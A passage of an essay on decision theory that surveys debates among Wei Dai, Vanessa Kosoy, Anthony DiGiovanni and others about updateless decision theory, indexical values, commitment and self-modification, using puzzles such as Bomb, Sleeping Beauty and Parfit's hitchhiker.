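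Armstrong answered that this buyer doesn't have a utility function over worlds, because she averages as a halfer does but ignores the worlds without her as a thirder does, which is inconsistent. While she doesn't know which person she is, she gives full weight to a heads world with one unidentified occupant. Once she knows that she is Ann, she gives full weight to the world with Ann and none to the world with Bob. To be consistent, she would have to give the unidentified world half weight from the beginning, and her price would then be 2/3 throughout.

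This answer works for physical selfishness, because someone who values only Ann pays up to 2/3 of a dollar both before and after learning her name. It works less well for psychological selfishness. Suppose Ann also values her double, has learned her name and is considering a ticket at 55 cents. If she assumes that Bob would follow the same rule on learning *his* name, she still counts his loss in the world without her and refuses the ticket, as she did before. If she thinks her choice affects only people who have been told that they are Ann, Bob's loss no longer depends on it, and she will pay up to 2/3 of a dollar. Even with fixed values, her maximum price stays at 50 cents only if she treats her decision and Bob's as linked.

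### The Bomb and the sum over persons

Years later, people debating a different puzzle came up with a general recipe for removing "me" from a utility function. The philosopher William MacAskill described the puzzle, called Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), which is about a close relative of UDT. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to learn which box you would take, and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She erred once in every trillion trillion predictions. She left a note that she had predicted you would take Right.

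Under functional decision theory, you should take Left. If your decision procedure outputs Left, the simulation almost certainly took Left too, so there would have been no bomb and you would have saved $100. MacAskill thought this absurd, because you can see the bomb. He held that someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the better one.

Dai thought one version of the argument succeeds against applying UDT to humans. Whether the argument works depends on what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees an empty box and you see a bomb, you know you are the real person and the predictor made a mistake, so UDT takes Right. If the simulation also sees a bomb, you can't tell which of the two you are. A selfish person might then choose Right, reasoning that a simulation ends as soon as it chooses and so has nothing to lose, while a real person who takes Left will burn.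 UDT can't reason this way because its utility function can't refer to "me", so it takes Left.

A commenter replied that before looking at the boxes, even this selfish person would have wanted to make a binding commitment to take Left. Dai agreed, but pointed out that the person hadn't made one. Without that commitment, taking Right seemed rational given the person's selfish values, and Dai didn't know how to argue otherwise without showing that something was wrong with those values.

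The commenter then suggested that in many simple cases a selfish person would do well to commit to UDT with a new utility function. The old function, *u*(*w*, *i*), scores world *w* from the point of view of person *i*. The new one adds up the scores from every point of view:

*u*′(*w*) = *u*(*w*, 1) + *u*(*w*, 2) + … + *u*(*w*, *n*).

In the Bomb case the simulation has nothing to gain or lose, so the sum is the real person's welfare, and UDT takes Left. In the incubator, *u*(*w*, *i*) is the money person *i* gains or loses. Buying scores −*x* on heads, where there is one person, and (1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*) = 2 − 2*x* on tails, where there are two. These are the total utilitarian's scores, so the break-even price is 2/3.

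"Money for Ann" also gives 2/3, but the two rules are very different. Someone who adopts the sum goes from wanting money for herself to wanting it equally for everyone the sum covers. At the copying machine, she would give her other copy the 2 units of pleasure. The recipe also has the choice between adding and averaging built into it. Dividing the sum by the number of people makes no difference when that number is fixed, but in the incubator it turns the total utilitarian into an average one and brings the price back down to 1/2. The commenter also noted that in messier worlds, the new function might treat two people alike even though they are not about to make the same decision.

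The same commenter proposed another option for a person who has already seen the bomb. They could adopt UDT from that moment on, with a function that counts only people who made no commitment before seeing the bomb. By then the prediction is in the past, and the commenter thought that UDT would take Right. So whether a commitment leads to Left or Right depends on when the person makes it.

Dai saw nothing wrong with that reasoning, but said that anyone who made such a commitment would no longer be selfish in the original, indexical sense. They would be selfish in a different, perhaps "alien or counterintuitive" way, and might reasonably want to think much longer before committing. Until they committed, UDT would be incompatible with the values they actually had. Dai added that people probably couldn't make the commitment binding without some future technology for modifying minds.

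## The case for giving up indexical values and the case for keeping them

Dai came to see this conflict as a problem for UDT as well as for people. In September 2023 he listed seven open problems that work on the theory had exposed, and he put the inconsistency of indexical values first. He wrote that UDT avoids this problem only by assuming that agents have no indexical values, and that humans seem to have them. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

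One alternative is *causal decision theory* (CDT), which judges each option by what choosing it would cause. A commenter suggested that supporters of CDT and UDT differ in their preferences in cases like Bomb. On this account, supporters of UDT and related theories value all copies of an agent equally, while supporters of CDT care only about the copy they find themselves to be, so arguing about which theory is rational is mostly arguing about words. Dai agreed that this explains why many people find UDT counterintuitive, though he noted that UDT also allows unequal weights for different copies if the weights stay fixed. But he thought the dispute was about more than words, because people who "just use CDT" and keep their indexical values would have a reason to get rid of both as soon as they could modify themselves.

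Another problem on Dai's list makes that incentive look less reliable. Suppose 90 per cent of a large population uses UDT, the rest use causal decision theory, and nobody can tell who is who. Random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The UDT agents cooperate, because most of their opponents will decide as they do, and average 1.8. The causal decision theorists defect and average 2.8, so they have no incentive to switch to UDT. One commenter thought this was no serious problem for UDT, because it is always an advantage to have others believe that their choices are linked to yours when you know they aren't. Even so, an agent's incentive to change its decision theory depends on the situations it expects to face.

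### Copies and future selves

Vanessa Kosoy argued for giving up indexical values in a reply to Dai's list. Kosoy helped develop infra-Bayesianism, which the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) introduces as a theory of learning for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. Some of the agents it describes care only about their own observations, but when several copies exist at once, each copy values all of them equally. Kosoy thought people's underlying values could still be like this. Kosoy argued that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so not doing so is a failure of rationality, comparable to hyperbolic discounting.

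Discounting means valuing a reward less the longer you have to wait for it. Under one hyperbolic rule, a reward *d* days away is worth its amount divided by 1 + *d*. Suppose that on day 10 you will choose between $100 that day and $190 on day 11.

| When you judge | $100 on day 10 | $190 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 95 |

On day 0 you want your later self to wait, but on day 10 you take the $100. The copied egoist changes its mind in much the same way. Before the copying, it prefers the generous option by 2 units to 1, and afterwards the chooser prefers the selfish one by 1 to 0. What changed is the reference of "now" in your case and of "me" in the egoist's, though neither of you learned anything new about the rewards or the buttons.

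Kosoy expected a rational agent to settle both disagreements by internal negotiation and end up with coherent values. This could work for the rewards if the same choice came up every ten days. On day 10, you lose 5 units of value by waiting but gain 6.7 if your day-20 self waits. So you gain from a resolution that ties the two choices together, and on day 20 you will be in the same position toward day 30.

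Two copies could make a similar bargain if each had a pair of buttons. If both chose the generous option, each would get 2 units instead of 1. In Dai's example, though, only one copy has buttons, so the other has nothing to offer in return. Kosoy's argument is a convincing reason to commit before the copying, when the agreement should be made, but it is a much weaker reason for a selfish chooser who never committed to act as if it had.

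The comparison also hides a difference between "now" and "me". Spohn (2024), in *Indexical utility*, points out that preferences containing "now" can stay constant while preferences about calendar dates change. If you always value "$100 in a week" at 10 and "$100 in six days" at 11, the value you place on receiving $100 on 8 November rises from 10 to 11 between 1 and 2 November, although your tastes haven't changed. This needn't reverse your preferences between rewards. Under exponential discounting, each extra day of waiting cuts a reward's value by the same percentage, so the ratio between the values of rewards on two dates never changes. At 10 per cent a day, $190 on day 11 is always worth 1.71 times as much as $100 on day 10.

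You can therefore go on preferring sooner to later without ever wanting to overrule your later self. But if two copies each favour themselves, they can't both be consistent with the person they came from. If each counts its own pleasure three times as heavily as the other's, one weighs the two pleasures 3 to 1 and the other 1 to 3, and the original person can't have agreed with both.

Dai doubted that Kosoy's research would solve the problems on his list as neatly as Kosoy hoped. Kosoy considered the theory's "monotonicity problem" much more serious for modelling humans than the disagreement between copies. One could accept its consequences by believing that experiences worse than death don't matter and that only the best-off of your copies counts. In Dai's torture case, one copy escapes unharmed whatever A does, so an agent with those values would have no reason to prefer the shorter torture.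 Kosoy disliked this solution. The alternatives were to find different mathematics or to concede that humans are not agents of this kind.

Kosoy was also working on a theory of how such agents bargain. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* credits Kosoy with the idea and presents it as a learning algorithm that arguably leads to efficient outcomes in repeated games. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Agents start by demanding their best possible payoff and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can secure what its members want. While answering Dai's questions, Kosoy found and withdrew some mistaken claims about this process. Two sufficiently similar agents reach an efficient outcome, but three or more may not, even if they are identical, which matters if copies are supposed to settle their differences by negotiating.

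Dai had not worked through the mathematics, but he still thought most of his problems were wide open. In his experience, a philosophical approach that looks close to success usually runs into new difficulties. Kosoy thought the progress so far supported the intuition behind UDT, but not any of the old attempts to formalise it.

### What self-preservation proofs assume

There are also mathematical results about which agents will leave themselves unchanged. Demski divides an agent into *agent-moments*, each of which makes one decision. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the chance, it would not want to modify the other.

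A short proof shows that the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that results depend only on behaviour, so an agent that rewrites itself to do something gains exactly as much as it would by doing it without the rewriting. Every policy that involves self-modification therefore has an equally good alternative that doesn't.

Every agent-moment in this proof has the same utility function and starting beliefs, so the result doesn't cover the copied egoist. Before the copying, the egoist would be just as happy for the chooser to be generous without modification. But an unmodified chooser scores the options differently and won't be generous, so the egoist can get what it wants only by modifying the chooser. The theorem shows that agents with constant, shared values can be stable, but it doesn't show that an agent with indexical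 values ought to become one.

Shared values aren't always enough for trust, either. In one of Demski's examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, learns that this is its second try, and chooses again. It earns $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for a mixture. An agent that uses the older version of UDT, which optimises one choice at a time, may press red both times because it expects its other choice to be red. It would want to modify itself even though its values never change.

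### Separate selves

Anthony DiGiovanni rejects the demand for consistency over time. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) defends changing your probabilities when you learn who or when you are, while also following *evidential decision theory*, which judges an option by the results you would expect given that you choose it.

Critics object that such people can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose Sleeping Beauty is a thirder and follows evidential decision theory. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is worth $1.50 to her on average. Each time she wakes, the bookmaker offers a bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. She now gives tails a probability of two thirds, and she knows that she will make the same choice on both tails wakings, so she values accepting at

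(1/3)(−19) + (2/3)(2 × 6) ≈ $1.67.

If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 however the coin lands. On heads she wins $17 and loses $19, and on tails she wins $12 and loses $14.

DiGiovanni replies that what she should do depends on what she can decide at the time. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she should commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, then when she wakes only the second bet is left to decide, and it is a good one by her own beliefs. He treats the counterfactual mugging the same way. He thinks you should commit to paying if you get the chance before the toss, but refuse if you face Omega after tails without having committed.

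He also notes that the objection assumes she cares about others in her situation as much as about herself. If she wants money only for the self who is awake now, the waking bet is worth (1/3)(−19) + (2/3)(6), or about −$2.33. She therefore turns it down, and her indexical values protect her from the certain loss.

DiGiovanni later cited the philosopher Brian Hedden's 2015 defence of *time-slice rationality* as a precedent. On this view, you today and you tomorrow are separate decision-makers, and each is rational if it chooses well by its own standards. Two people can each choose rationally and still produce a result that is bad for both. Hedden holds that the same is true of one person's successive selves, so a loss they cause together doesn't prove that any of them was irrational.

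For the copied egoist, this means the earlier self should bind the chooser if it can, but an unbound chooser should take its 1 unit. Dai and Kosoy also think the earlier self has reason to bind the chooser, so the dispute is about what an unbound chooser should do.

In an essay against dynamic consistency, DiGiovanni argues that an earlier self does not bind the chooser just by forming an intention. He says your intention no more obliges your later self than your support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it. You may get yourself to the gym by intending to go, but only because your later self also has reasons to go, such as getting stronger. He grants that your earlier self may benefit if you come to believe that updateless choices are rational, but he worries that people overestimate the power of their intentions and make sacrifices without getting the benefits of a real commitment.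 They also apply updateless reasoning where no earlier self existed to want the commitment, as with the people created by the incubator.

A harder case for this view is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him once you reach the city. In the desert, you would gladly rig a bomb to blow off your arm if you failed to pay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why you shouldn't then skip the bomb and simply pay. DiGiovanni compares this to a case in which your mother finds you and the driver in the city, and the frail, harmless driver demands that she burn $5. She values your survival as much as you do, but you are already safe, so she has no reason to burn the money.

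The comparison leaves out that the driver's decision to rescue you depended on a prediction about you, not about your mother. A defender of UDT can say that you are alive partly because you are someone who pays. DiGiovanni can agree but reply that refusing now won't put you back in the desert. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of such payments as cooperation with your past self, a consideration separate from decision theory. That makes UDT's advice easier to accept, but someone with DiGiovanni's view can still ask why they owe their past self anything.

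### Caring only about the real world

Rejecting UDT doesn't require selfishness, as the famine charity version of the mugging shows. In a separate exchange with Dai, a commenter who shared DiGiovanni's view of commitments said they cared only about the real world, and so not about people in worlds where a coin landed differently. "The real world" works like an indexical, since people in different possible worlds would use it to refer to different worlds.

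Dai found this view puzzling. Your later self knows more than you do about which world is real, so if you both care only about the real world, it seems strange for you to overrule your later self. The commenter answered with the hitchhiker. In the desert you want the driver to predict that you will pay, but once you are at the cash machine, paying gains you nothing. This explains how both selves can share a goal and still disagree, because the earlier self wants to influence a prediction that the later self can no longer affect.

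Dai thought the wish to overrule later selves would make more sense for someone who believed that all possible worlds exist and whose concern narrowed to the worlds they might be in. The earlier and later selves would then have different values. But this way of being altruistic seemed counterintuitive to him.

### Most agents and your fifteen-year-old self

Dai made two other arguments in the comments on DiGiovanni's post. In the first, an agent expects its future self to act against its present preferences, either because that self will update on what it sees or because it will have indexical values. The agent doesn't want to dictate particular actions, since its future self may have more computing power and be better at working out what to do. It does best to make itself updateless and remove its indexical values, leaving the detailed decisions for later. Dai expected this situation to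 be common. If so, most agent-moments in the universe will come from agents that changed themselves in this way or were built updateless. He found it strange that updating on who you are could be philosophically correct when almost nobody would be doing it.

DiGiovanni saw nothing strange in this, because those agents were bound by their predecessors not to update, and he was not. He added that an agent making itself updateless should use its current beliefs, so that it keeps the benefit of everything it has learned by then.

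This is a good answer to an argument from numbers. One agent that modifies itself and then makes a million decisions adds a million updateless agent-moments, but they all result from a single choice. The count might still matter somewhat, because these agents would have changed by their own standards, without anyone forcing them. But they chose how their successors should act, while DiGiovanni asks how someone without such a predecessor should act.

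Dai conceded that updating might be correct for people with indexical values, and that we might happen to be among the few who have them. That left open whether we should have them. He could imagine the answer going either way, and felt he was in essentially the same position as in 2011, when he couldn't choose between freezing, rewinding and keeping.

His other argument is about which beliefs to use. Suppose you aren't yet sure that being updateless is right, but you resolve that if you ever become convinced, you will judge policies by the beliefs you hold today rather than the ones you hold then. Dai saw nothing to stop you from doing this. But once convinced, you might reflect that you would have made the same resolution at 15 if you had heard of the idea, that you failed to do so only through a mistake or an accident of history, and that you can correct this by acting as if you had.

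The choice between freezing and rewinding makes a practical difference. Suppose you saw a coin land tails when you were 20, and today Omega asks you to pay because of that toss. You would refuse if you used your current beliefs, but you would pay if you used the beliefs you had at 15, before the toss. DiGiovanni advises using the beliefs you have when you modify yourself, which Dai interpreted as a form of freezing. Going back to the beliefs you had at 15 is closer to rewinding.

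DiGiovanni replied that he had made no mistake by his present standards. A hypothetical younger self, asked to choose between plans, might have wanted something else, but he doesn't judge from that standpoint now. He also doubted that adopting old beliefs later would bring all the benefits of having committed earlier. For example, if you hoped to cooperate with people whose beliefs resemble yours today, your choice may no longer be linked to theirs once your beliefs diverge.

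Another commenter asked whether you would want your ten-year-old self to be able to lock in its outlook forever. This is a strong objection to freezing a child's values, but a weaker one to using a child's starting beliefs, because an updateless agent can still use what it learns. Demski gives a version of the mugging in which you watch some practice tosses of a coin with unknown bias before the real toss. Omega asks you for $10 on heads, and on tails it gives you $100 if it predicts you would have paid on heads. If Omega predicts only what you would do after seeing those particular practice tosses, a UDT agent uses them to estimate the bias and pays unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. If the prediction covers every set of tosses you might have seen, a UDT agent ignores the evidence and treats the coin as fair.

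The starting beliefs still have to be reasonable. Demski points out that an agent with limited computing power may begin with almost arbitrary beliefs, because it hasn't had time to think. A person who keeps rewinding to their starting beliefs may therefore trust judgements that are hardly reliable.

Dai thought that a formula couldn't settle the choice for humans, because the conscious mind runs on ideas rather than on a decision theory with a well-defined utility function. He thought philosophers may yet come up with new considerations. DiGiovanni agreed with this description and saw no conflict with his own view.

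In the separate exchange, Dai wrote that he no longer fully endorsed UDT, though he still preferred it to any other specific theory he knew. He thought that if his future self followed something like it, it would be because that self considered it right, not because he had committed to it. Elsewhere he wrote that he was unsure whether indexical values are philosophically justified in humans, and that they are probably irrelevant or undesirable in AIs. But he was even more opposed to building UDT into AIs than to binding himself to it, because if the theory is reflectively consistent, the AIs might never stop using it.
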